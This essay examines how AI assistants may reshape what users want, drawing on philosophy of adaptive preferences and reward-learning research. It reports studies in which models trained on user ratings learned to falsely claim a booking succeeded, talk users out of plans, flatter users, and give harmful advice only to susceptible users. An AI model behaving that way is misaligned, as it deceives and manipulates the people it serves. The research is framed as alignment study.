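If Joan thinks the chance is 95% and she is right, she should switch. If it is really 60%, switching leaves her 1.2 worse off, a mistake that a correct estimate would have prevented. But her estimate doesn't have to be exact. If she believes 95% and the truth is 80%, she overtrusts the assistant but still picks the better book. If she trusts it too little, believing 70% when the truth is 95%, she stays with the interviews and forgoes 1.6.

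Trusting the assistant the right amount helps her much less if her opinion of the interviews has changed. Suppose they now seem like a chore compared with the newspapers, and she thinks a book of interviews is worth only 7. Its score falls to 2. Even if she knows that the assistant succeeds with newspapers only 60% of the time, she switches, because the newspapers' score of 3.8 is still higher. The break-even chance has dropped from 75% to 37.5%.

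Lowering the value she places on the interviews can hurt her even when switching to the newspapers is right. At a 95% chance of success, she should choose the newspapers whether she values the interviews at 10 or at 7. Suppose a new version of the assistant then handles dialect well and cuts the effort of the interviews to 2. If she still values them at 10, they score 8 and she should go back to them, but if she has lowered their value to 7, they score 5 and she stays with the newspapers.

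She may also never make the comparison. In the original story, Joan only ever agreed to one more search at a time, so knowing the exact success rate would have made no difference.

### Sour grapes

The arithmetic takes Joan's values as given. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016; first published in 1983) explains why that can go wrong. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would conclude that keeping him from the grapes does no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he can't have them. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences, and asked why they should decide what is just.

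Joan makes a similar mistake if she lowers the value of the interviews to 7 because they are harder than the alternative. She has already subtracted 5 for the effort, so she counts the difficulty twice.

The fable fits Joan imperfectly, because the interviews are still within her reach. They are even slightly easier than before, though the newspapers have become much easier. Elster suggested ruling out adaptive preferences by checking whether a person is free to do otherwise. Joan can telephone a neighbour any morning she likes, so by that standard her lower opinion of the interviews isn't adaptive. That seems to be a weakness in the standard, since she counts the difficulty twice whether the interviews are impossible or only tedious. The philosophers' examples can't show how often people lower their opinion of something because an alternative got easier, which is a question for psychologists.

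Joan might have a good reason to think less of the interviews: perhaps the first three were dull and the neighbours told her nothing new. Elster distinguished this kind of learning from adaptation partly by whether the change reverses. People who come to prefer the country because they live there may prefer the city again when they move back, but people seldom unlearn what experience has taught them. Joan's choice of book should depend on the effort involved, but her opinion of what each book is worth should not. If she found the interviews fascinating again as soon as the assistant could handle dialect, the difficulty had probably caused her loss of interest.

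Another sign is that she applies a different standard. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, some adaptive preferences involve an error in which people change the content of their reasons for them. Joan wanted the interviews for the way her neighbours talked. If she now complains that they contain few dates, she is faulting them for lacking something she never wanted from them.

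Elster did not object to people who see that their options are limited and deliberately cultivate wants they can satisfy, which he called character planning. But he struggled to say how this differs from the fox's change of mind. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that the real explanation of his preference could not remain the explanation if he knew about it. One of Colburn's examples is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People who then want ice cream think they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find a reason of their own or regard the wish as an unwelcome craving. Colburn rejects the more obvious answer, that the fox's change of mind is unconscious, because most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food or sleep.

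Joan can use this as a test. She can go on thinking "I'm using the newspapers because they're quicker" even when she knows exactly how she came to think it. But if she came to think "The interviews weren't telling me much" because she had spent an evening correcting a bad transcript, she could hardly go on believing it on that basis once she noticed.

### Contentment as evidence

Joan may be delighted with her newspaper history. But in *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen (1985) argued that contentment of this kind is weaker evidence of how well someone is doing than it seems. He described someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or custom has made satisfied with life, and denied that such a person is doing well. He also thought a person could learn to be happy without something and still value it. A satisfaction survey would detect the happiness but not whether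 the person still values what they lack.

Nussbaum recounts an example from Sen. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta. Nearly half the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, even though widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. A government that relied on these answers would have treated the men first.

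Sen's examples include people who never wanted what they lacked, while Elster's fox wanted the grapes at first and then stopped. This difference matters for assistants because more people will use one from the time they start learning a craft. Joan remembers planning a dozen interviews, but a student who has only ever written local history from digitised newspapers has no such plan to look back on and could be just as contented.

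Nussbaum thinks Elster's approach condemns too much, since it covers someone who gave up a dream of singing opera as well as the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. In her view, telling harmless adaptation from the harmful kind requires an account of what people have a right to, such as health, bodily safety and equal treatment at work, because knowing how a preference formed isn't enough. A short man who gives up on professional basketball has not adapted badly, but feudal subjects who didn't aspire to political equality had, because they had a right to it.

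By that standard, Joan has no complaint. Nobody has a right to write a book of interviews, and it would be wrong to compare her loss with the widows'. Nussbaum lists emotional attachments among her goods, so her theory would apply to some uses of assistants, such as when a person gives up their friends because a chatbot is easier company. But it hardly applies to most of what people do with these tools. Whether Joan has lost anything depends on her own standards, but the assistant may have changed them.

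### Value capture

The fox undervalues something he can't get, but people can also come to overvalue something because it is easy to measure. *Value Capture* (C. Thi Nguyen, 2024) gives the example of a couple, John and Shelley, on a long-planned holiday in Europe with an old friend. They refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't yet walked enough steps for their Fitbits. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than their reasons for going to the opera or the dinners.

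Value capture occurs when someone whose values are subtle, or still forming, adopts a simplified version from outside and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to themselves. Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* published its list, law schools had different missions, and choosing among them made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Nguyen concentrates on institutions, but Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a definition from a recent interview that also covers being "near a technology".

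Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. People buy step counters because they want the push, and ready-made values save them a lot of painful thought, but those values fit them poorly. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Nguyen argues that people find out what suits them by trying a goal, noticing whether they are absorbed or bored, and adjusting it. A person who keeps the official score as given never makes that adjustment. When Nguyen took up rock climbing and pursued the standard difficulty grades, he was miserable. Climbing became restful when he looked for elegant climbs and did them delicately.

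Joan's assistant doesn't score her drafts, so the idea applies to her only loosely. But suppose it displayed, at the top of each page, the share of statements that had a published source. A page on which three neighbours disagree about the fire would score close to zero. Joan might still sincerely say that her book was about how people talked, while revising every page to raise the score. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the measure changes how a person applies a value but not how they describe it. Researchers who asked Joan about her aims before and after a year with the assistant would find no change.

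The same figure would do no harm if she treated it as a rough guide and occasionally considered whether it was improving the book. Nguyen doesn't count this as capture, though he suspects many cases of capture begin this way. People have told him that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health and realized years later that they had forgotten about health.

Nguyen and Colburn have different concerns, which lead to different advice. If the problem is covert influence, as Colburn argues, telling Joan about the influence should largely solve it. Nguyen explained the harm as a loss of autonomy in an earlier draft, but abandoned that argument and now argues that the problem is poor fit. Telling Joan may not solve that problem, because a measure she adopted knowingly could still suit her badly.

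### The charge of paternalism

If Joan's contentment doesn't settle whether she has lost something, somebody else may claim the right to settle it for her. Nussbaum reports that feminists who criticise women's acceptance of bad conditions are constantly accused of having no right to tell real women what is good for them. The charge would be at least as awkward for a software company that told its customers they didn't really want what they kept asking for.

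Nussbaum answers partly by limiting what follows from the criticism. She wants governments to give people opportunities they may decline, without making anyone live in an approved way. She also keeps people's desires as a check. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about it. Afterwards they protested to the local government for water and electricity, and they would not have chosen to go back. Their later judgement supports the programme as an outsider's opinion could not.

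The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's approach insults many disabled people. If it treats a disabled life as lacking some basic good, it implies that anyone content with such a life has adapted to misfortune and that their opinion can be ignored. Begon replies that calling a preference "adaptive" can mean either that it is a poor guide to the person's own interests or that it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow who feeds her children before herself may be acting rationally in a terrible situation, but her acceptance of hunger is no reason to spend less on feeding widows.

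The distinction also applies to assistants. Suppose a company's records show that users hardly ever bring its assistant dialect recordings. The company would be wrong to conclude that they don't want help with dialect, since they may have stopped asking because the transcripts were poor. The company can recognise this without telling Joan that she is confused about her book. Nussbaum describes a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that laws can't be justified simply by appealing to preferences they helped create. Leaving users alone is likewise less neutral than it sounds, because an assistant's uneven abilities affect what users want whether or not anyone intends it.

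These replies justify making the interviews easier or mentioning them, but not withholding newspaper reports for Joan's own good. Even mentioning the interviews has a drawback, because people change their minds for good reasons, and a program that keeps bringing up last year's plan is irritating and quite possibly wrong.

### Four criteria

Four criteria for reasonable adaptation come out of these arguments.

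1. Awareness: the person knows that they are making a choice, and their reason for it would survive their learning where it came from.
2. Accurate beliefs: they are right enough about the tool to be on the correct side of the break-even point.
3. Live alternatives: they could still do something else, in practice as well as in principle.
4. Endorsement on reflection: they would approve of the change once they saw how it came about.

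The versions of Joan's switch fail in different places.

| Joan's switch to newspapers | Awareness | Accurate beliefs | Live alternatives | Endorsement on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She compares the books and knows the chance of success is 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She thinks the chance is 95%, but it is 60% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| She marks the interviews down because they are the harder option | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
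| She never notices that she is choosing | No | Yes | For a while | Doubtful |

Better information about the assistant would fix only the second of these cases. Requiring awareness covers more of them, but the requirement has to be modest. Colburn asks only that people would endorse their values if they reflected on them, and gives the example of a gifted geneticist and pianist who works on a cure for cancer without ever having weighed it against a concert career. Her life is no less her own for that. Joan likewise doesn't need to deliberate over every search.

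Live alternatives matter partly because some of them expire. In ten years Joan could still read the newspapers in the archive, but she could no longer find the neighbours on the street to interview them. Suppose she has time for both books, and half the neighbours will have died before she starts the second. If she does the interviews first, that book scores 5 and the newspaper book scores 6.6, for a total of 11.6. If she starts with the newspapers, she gets 6.6 and then only half a book of interviews, which scores 2.5 (a value of 5 minus 2.5 for producing it), for a total of 9.1. She should therefore start with the interviews, even though that book has the lower score. An assistant that makes the newspapers easy to work on tonight pushes her towards the wrong order, even if its success rate is excellent.

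Endorsement on reflection is the hardest of the four to apply, because the change can affect the reflection too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. On reflection she sides with obedience, but her upbringing produced that judgment too. After two years among the newspapers, Joan might believe that serious history rests on documents and that gossip was never a proper subject. She would then endorse the switch wholeheartedly, even though it would have dismayed her when she was planning a dozen interviews. The same problem of which self to consult arises in formal models of changing preferences. Requiring Joan to know everything about every alternative first wouldn't solve it, since nobody could meet that standard. It would help to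 ask her early, while both books are still possible and she can remember why she wanted the first one.

### A device that widens a person's aims

Amira, another invented example, cannot use her hands. For years she said cooking didn't interest her. Then she got a robotic arm, which she and a program control together, and within six months she was cooking for friends every Sunday. Her aims changed because of what a machine does well, as Joan's did, and almost anyone would call the change a gain.

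Barnes warns against assuming that Amira's earlier indifference was sour grapes. She may simply have had other things to care about, and found a new interest when it became possible. Begon's approach allows for this. People need some experience of an opportunity before their rejection of it is good evidence about what others should be offered. Amira's old remark was therefore no argument against providing such arms, but that doesn't mean she was wrong about her own life. If she tries cooking for a year and then gives it up, her opinion counts for more.

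Her case also shows that live alternatives must include things a person can do only with the device. Amira could not cook unaided, and if that made it unreasonable to fit her plans to the arm, most use of assistive technology would be unreasonable too. Begon treats a wheelchair as giving its user mobility, so the remaining obstacle is the building without a ramp. Likewise, Amira's abilities include what she can do with the arm, and the criterion should be whether she has a real choice of aims while using it. Her new aims are still her own, though they are insecure because she depends on the arm's maker, who could stop supporting it.

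A device can widen someone's aims overall and still lead them to drop a few. Amira's assistive arm handles jars and pans well but crushes soft fruit, so she bakes bread and leaves out the tarts. That is a sensible adaptation if she says she skips tarts because the arm ruins raspberries, but if she has started to say that tarts are overrated, she may be a little like the fox in the fable, who decided the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them.

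### A person with no settled aim

In the last invented case, Tom has inherited four boxes of family papers and tells his assistant he would like to do something with them. The assistant is good at matching names to public records, so it suggests a family tree. Tom agrees and enjoys making it.

The switching calculation is useless here, because Tom has no earlier aim to switch from and no idea what the alternatives are worth to him. He can meet all four criteria, but that settles little. He knows he accepted a suggestion, he is right that the assistant is good at family trees, and he could stop tomorrow. He would endorse the tree on reflection, but he would probably have endorsed a memoir or a book of his grandmother's recipes just as readily. Schiller and colleagues ask whether an assistant should preserve people's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes to them, but Tom has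 hardly any existing preferences here to preserve.

Nguyen's definition of value capture includes people who take a ready-made value as a shortcut instead of working one out. But taking a first idea from somebody else is normal, and often the only way to begin. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend who explained what she heard in it, and he then developed his own taste. He thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still valued exactly the same things in it as she did.

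How Tom got the aim, then, matters less than whether he can keep changing it. An assistant that infers goals may make this harder than a friend would. Schiller and colleagues worry that a system built to predict people well could hold them to their existing preferences and make it harder for them to discover that they want something different. Tom might get bored with the family tree in March and linger over a letter about his grandmother's first job. If the assistant then relies on three months of genealogical requests and offers him another census, the shortcut has started to hold him back.

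## Can training reward an assistant for changing what its user wants?

Joan's assistant gained nothing when she turned to the newspapers. But developers often train assistants on users' ratings, and this training can sometimes reward an assistant more for changing what people want than for helping them get it.

Suppose Joan rates her assistant every week from 0 to 10. While she wants to write a book of interviews, she gives it 4 because its transcripts are poor. If she wanted to write a history based on newspapers, she would give it 9. Changing her mind would take two weeks of hints that old people's memories are unreliable, and the hints would annoy her enough that she would give it 2 in each of those weeks. Over ten weeks, the assistant would earn 40 points by helping with the interviews and 76 by changing her mind (two weeks at 2 and eight at 9). Training on ratings strengthens whatever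 raises them, so it can reward the assistant for changing what Joan wants, even though the developer may have hoped it would improve the transcripts.

Training can teach a program to change what its user wants even if nobody intends it and the program has no plan to do so. Training tries many variations of a reply and makes the better-rated ones more likely. Some replies about a bad tape will happen to end with a remark that newspapers may be a better source. If people who read that remark drift towards newspapers and later give higher ratings, and the training method credits the remark with those ratings, the program will make the remark more often. A training objective has an influence incentive when changing the user's preferences increases the reward.

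### A model in which preferences change

Researchers usually describe training by reward with a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended it to people whose preferences can change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

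- a set S of possible states of the world
- a set Θ of cognitive states the person could be in, where a cognitive state θ covers anything in the person that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set A of actions for the assistant
- a rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the assistant's action
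- a reward function R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) for each θ, which gives the score that a person in that cognitive state would give to a step

Unlike in an assistance game, where θ stays fixed from the start, the assistant's action here can change θ. Each reward function can also score steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Joan in January has an opinion about what the assistant should do for her in June, and she may disagree with it by then.

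The model therefore doesn't say what the assistant should maximise until somebody decides whose opinion counts at each step. One obvious choice is to let people judge each step as it happens, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

U = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps included in the sum. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time come close to maximising this sum.

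### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing conspiracy theories at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and showing them at 100.

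The first act of influence costs the program 100 points, because the natural Bob is still the judge. Every later one earns 100.

| Horizon | Total if the program never influences Bob | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob at once and keep him converted, although he hated the idea at the start.

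A defender of real-time reward could accept this, since Bob ends up with more satisfaction in total. Carroll and colleagues reply that the total is meaningful only if a point from the natural Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted one, which philosophers and economists dispute. Bob also couldn't protect himself by exaggerating his scores. If he scored his conversion at −10,000 to prevent it, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

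The same numbers can also describe a happier case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She scores a nudge from an AI personal trainer at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the program to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two alike. The cases differ in how each change came about and whether it was for the better, which philosophical tests of a changed preference try to establish.

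### Holding people to what they wanted first

If later preferences are suspect, a designer could score every step by the person's initial preferences, replacing θ_t with θ_0 in the formula. This removes the reward for converting Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he somehow returns to his natural state and asks the program to stop.

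Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it can also block good changes. Suppose Joan finds a set of letters in the archive and realises they would make a better book than the interviews. An assistant scored by what she wanted in January would score higher if she never found them. Measuring her preferences again every few months might not help, because if the assistant has kept them from changing, she will report the same ones as before.

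Scoring an assistant by a user's initial preferences can even reward it for changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant scored by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the new Derek would rate every step at −10. With larger numbers, satisfying someone's initial preferences could leave them arbitrarily unhappy.

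### How far ahead the scoring looks

Bob is safe from a program that counts only two steps, and Carroll and colleagues found that a short horizon can help prevent influence in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and training with a shorter horizon can't discover them. Others are possible within a short horizon but leave too little time to make up for the reward lost at the start. The researchers also proved a partial converse for a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return from the second to the first. If the program can earn a higher average reward in the long run by causing the change than it ever could without it, then maximising real-time reward will favour the change once the horizon is long enough.

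But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does. A clickbait headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later. A program that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that counts later clicks too can score better by avoiding it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The drawback is that a longer horizon may reward other strategies, such as encouraging a viewing habit that takes weeks to form.

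There may be no safe horizon length. In another of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. After five steps, influence has earned 4 points in total, against 5 for leaving the person alone. After six, it leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead through the fifteenth step before falling behind at the sixteenth. Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, and lengthening it from ten to twenty would remove that incentive.

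Chatbot developers seem to train over fairly short time horizons. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that training mostly reinforces replies that feel supportive in the moment, because companies seldom measure longer-term outcomes and can't easily turn them into training signals. If so, flattery and other clickbait-like behaviour are a more likely risk at present than a sustained effort to change someone's goals. That could change as developers train agents on tasks that last for days.

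### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. Most roughly match approaches that researchers had already built or proposed.

| Notion of alignment | How it judges what the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Converts Bob even if only one step counts |
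| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Locks preferences in, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had at each step without the assistant | Gives no credit for improving on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the assistant must leave them to develop as they would have without it | Often permits only inaction |
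| Myopic reward | By current preferences, counting only the next step | Chooses clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose wrongly, and satisfying even the right set may change the person |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

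The standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

The researchers' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if each of the person's possible selves would consider it at least as good as having no assistant. The assistant must choose a qualifying policy that couldn't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. The rule allows influence that every self would welcome, but it forbids converting Bob, whose natural self objects, or nudging Diana, whose tired self objects.

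The researchers conclude that each notion either permits unwanted influence or forbids too much. Their evidence is a handful of tiny examples, which can show that a rule isn't safe everywhere but not how often it would fail in practice. Real-time reward works for Derek, for example, because it leaves him alone. A developer who knew what kinds of influence were likely in a particular product could reasonably choose a rule that handles those well. This is much harder for a general-purpose assistant, which may have users like Bob, Derek and Diana.

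### What experiments have found

Training on real people's ratings strengthens habits that please them in the short term. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one with a description of the person in its instructions, one fine-tuned on everybody's earlier ratings, and one fine-tuned to fit that person's own ratings. People preferred the two fine-tuned models, which were also wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

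Fitting a model to each individual added little to training on everyone's ratings, so most of the effect didn't depend on learning a particular person's weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits people rewarded may harm them over time. But their experiment took less than an hour on average and measured which model people liked, not whether the models changed what people wanted.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether preference models, the scoring programs that stand in for human judges during training, favour disempowering replies, meaning ones that could weaken people's hold on their own beliefs, values or actions. The researchers generated several replies to the same message with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and let a preference model pick the best. Generating more replies imitates stronger training. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes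 chose a potentially disempowering one when a better alternative was available. This shows that the scoring can favour the wrong reply, though a reply that could disempower someone doesn't always do so. The researchers suggest that people may themselves favour such replies in the short term.

An incentive written into a model's instructions seems to matter much less. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models on six tasks and found that verbal incentives, such as telling a model that user satisfaction is its main metric, had no apparent effect on manipulation unless the task's rewards backed them up. A company therefore can't assume that deleting such a line from the instructions will undo what the model learned from training on satisfaction.

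*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is older but reports the most direct test, which repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather in New York.

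The second tactic closely resembles what happened to Joan. The assistant couldn't do what the user wanted, so it made the user want something else. Unlike in Joan's case, it learned to do this from the ratings.

The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the assistant no longer learned to lie, but it talked users out of their trips more often. A doubt about the weather is harder to recognise as harmful than a false confirmation because it looks like friendly advice. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the models' results on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in a therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data.

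In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. When only 2% of users would do so, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Results averaged across all users would hardly reveal this behaviour.

These users were all simulated, and the researchers had set them up to reward the behaviour in question. Simulated users can differ from real ones, as Kirk and colleagues found when they repeated their own experiment with them. The simulated users ranked the four models much as people had, but they predicted individual judgements poorly and discussed different topics. The booking experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find and strengthen this kind of steering when some users reward it, but weak evidence about how often commercial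 assistants do it. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show whether longer horizons are dangerous.

### Three causes of a changed aim

An assistant can also change someone's aims even when training doesn't reward it for doing so. This can happen when its guesses about what the person wants become self-confirming, or when it is better at helping with some goals than others.

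An assistant's incentive to influence its users comes from its training objective, which need not be user satisfaction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system appears to serve people's wishes while gradually moving them towards wants that are commercially or politically valuable to somebody else.

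An assistant can reinforce its own guess about what a user wants if it ignores its influence on what the user does. Suppose the assistant thinks Joan is equally likely to be writing a newspaper history or a book of interviews, and offers her five newspaper articles. She would open each with a probability of 0.9 if she were writing the newspaper history and 0.8 if she were writing the interviews, since an article already on the screen is easy to open. If she opens all five, the probability that she is writing the newspaper history should rise from 50% to about 64%. But if the assistant treats each opened article as a search she thought of herself, which would be three times as likely if she were writing the newspaper history, it will be more than 99% sure. It will then offer her little except newspaper articles, and Joan may gradually come to want to write the newspaper history.

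An assistant can change what Joan wants even if no objective rewards the change and it is only trying to find out what she wants. But if its developer trains it to predict her next request, and its suggestions affect that request, then making her more predictable improves its score. The assistant then has an incentive to influence her, in addition to its faulty inference.

An assistant's uneven ability can change what its user wants without any reward for doing so or any inference about the user. A search engine that had learned nothing about Joan and was never trained on her ratings could draw her away from the interviews simply by being so good with newspapers. Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives broadly enough to include some accidental effects, so they might count this case if every policy that helped Joan best also changed her aim. The causes are still worth separating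 because they call for different remedies.

| Remedy | Influence incentive | Self-confirming inference | Uneven ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what training rewards or how far ahead it looks | Can remove it, but may create another | No effect, unless training rewards prediction | No effect |
| Discount evidence that the assistant's own suggestions produced | No effect | Corrects the false confidence | No effect |
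| Improve the weak skills | Removes the gain from steering people away from them | Little effect | Removes the cause |

The last row suggests that a company worried about influence should work on its assistant's weaknesses as well as its training objective. If the assistant were as good with dialect as with newspapers, Joan would give it 9 either way, so it would gain nothing by changing what she wants. This wouldn't help Bob, because changing what he wants raises the assistant's score by making him much more enthusiastic, not because the assistant is bad at anything.

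Discounting evidence also has to start early, before the suggestions change what the user wants. If Joan has followed them for so long that she now really wants a newspaper history, an assistant with perfect inference will correctly conclude that she does.

Developers could find out why people's aims drift by changing one thing at a time. They could compare versions of an assistant from before and after training on ratings, then switch off its memory of the user, and then make it equally skilled at two kinds of task. If aims still drifted with the version not trained on ratings and with memory off, but stopped drifting when the skills were equal, that would rule out the training incentive and the assistant's inferences about the user as causes.

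### Which changes are legitimate?

All these remedies aim to reduce an assistant's influence, but some influence is the reason people want an assistant. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences always form through interaction with tools and other people, so designers should govern an assistant's influence rather than try to eliminate it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose an assistant that tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, over a whole course of events, subject to five constraints.

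1. Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is with the course of events when they look back from the end.
3. Bounded influence limits how far preferences move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
4. Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow.
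5. Empowerment under uncertainty tells the assistant to preserve the person's ability to shape their future when it is unsure what they want.

Together, these would probably protect Bob, at least if the conspiracy theories are false, because the program would be spreading factual errors. Joan is a harder case because she believes nothing false, and reflective endorsement, like final reward, relies on preferences that may already have changed. Inner coherence may even favour the drift. While Joan valued the interviews but kept choosing the newspapers, her values conflicted with her short-term wants, and that conflict ended once she stopped valuing the interviews.

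That leaves bounded influence to do most of the work. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

where B is a budget for the total and δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change. As written, though, Δ(t) is the whole gap that has built up by time t, not the amount added at that step. The second rule would therefore allow a sudden change up to the limit and forbid a slow one that went past it.

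The first rule handles lasting changes poorly. Suppose Joan's interest in the interviews falls by 0.3 on some scale and stays there for 50 weeks, which uses up 15 units of the budget. If Amira, whose robotic arm let her take up cooking, gains 0.3 of interest in cooking and keeps it for 50 weeks, that also uses up 15 units. The rule counts her gain the same as Joan's loss, and any lasting change, however welcome, will eventually exceed a fixed budget.

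Kanwal and Tran say that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no help at all. Similarly, if the baseline for Amira were a person who helped her cook, the gap might disappear. But then the choice of baseline determines which changes are acceptable, and the theory leaves that choice open, along with how to represent the layers of preference, how to measure distances between them and where to set the limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and present their work as a sketch for others to develop. They report no experiments. For now, the theory is mainly useful as a list of things to check, several of which a simple satisfaction score doesn't measure.

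In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed another approach, in which an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward and point out that nobody can reach that ideal state, so nobody can supply ratings from it. A designer would have to guess what the ideal Joan thinks about gossip and newspapers, and could easily mistake their own opinion for hers.

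Carroll and colleagues also mention the more modest possibility of letting people judge changes in their preferences directly. Their model can't express this, because its reward functions score what the assistant does, not the move from one set of preferences to another. With that addition, Joan could say in January that she would be happy to have her mind changed by something she found in the archive, but not by bad transcripts. The assistant would still have to work out which of the two had changed her mind.

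## Can an assistant help without guessing the goal?

An assistant can't misjudge what a person wants if it doesn't try to work it out, so some researchers have proposed that assistants should increase what people can bring about and leave the choice of goal to them. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to wherever it thinks they are going, or it could push the objects aside and let them walk, which helps whatever their destination.

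The idea would suit Tom, who inherited four boxes of family papers and has no plan for them. An assistant that transcribed and indexed every page would help him whether he later decided to make a family tree, write a memoir or compile a book of his grandmother's recipes, and it wouldn't have to suggest any of these projects.

To train an assistant this way, designers need a number that rises as a person gains control over events. Most use empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next.

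### How to measure empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the measure of that name by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do. Klyubin and colleagues proposed the measure in 2005 for artificial agents and animals, which might benefit from seeking situations with many options when they have no particular task. Research on assistance applies the measure to the user rather than to the agent itself.

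Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The person's actions go in at one end, and a later state of the world comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information (in bits) that the actions could pass on to the later state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here, s is the current situation, A is the person's next action or series of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The maximum covers every way the person could choose their actions, so empowerment measures what they could do, however unlikely they are to do it.

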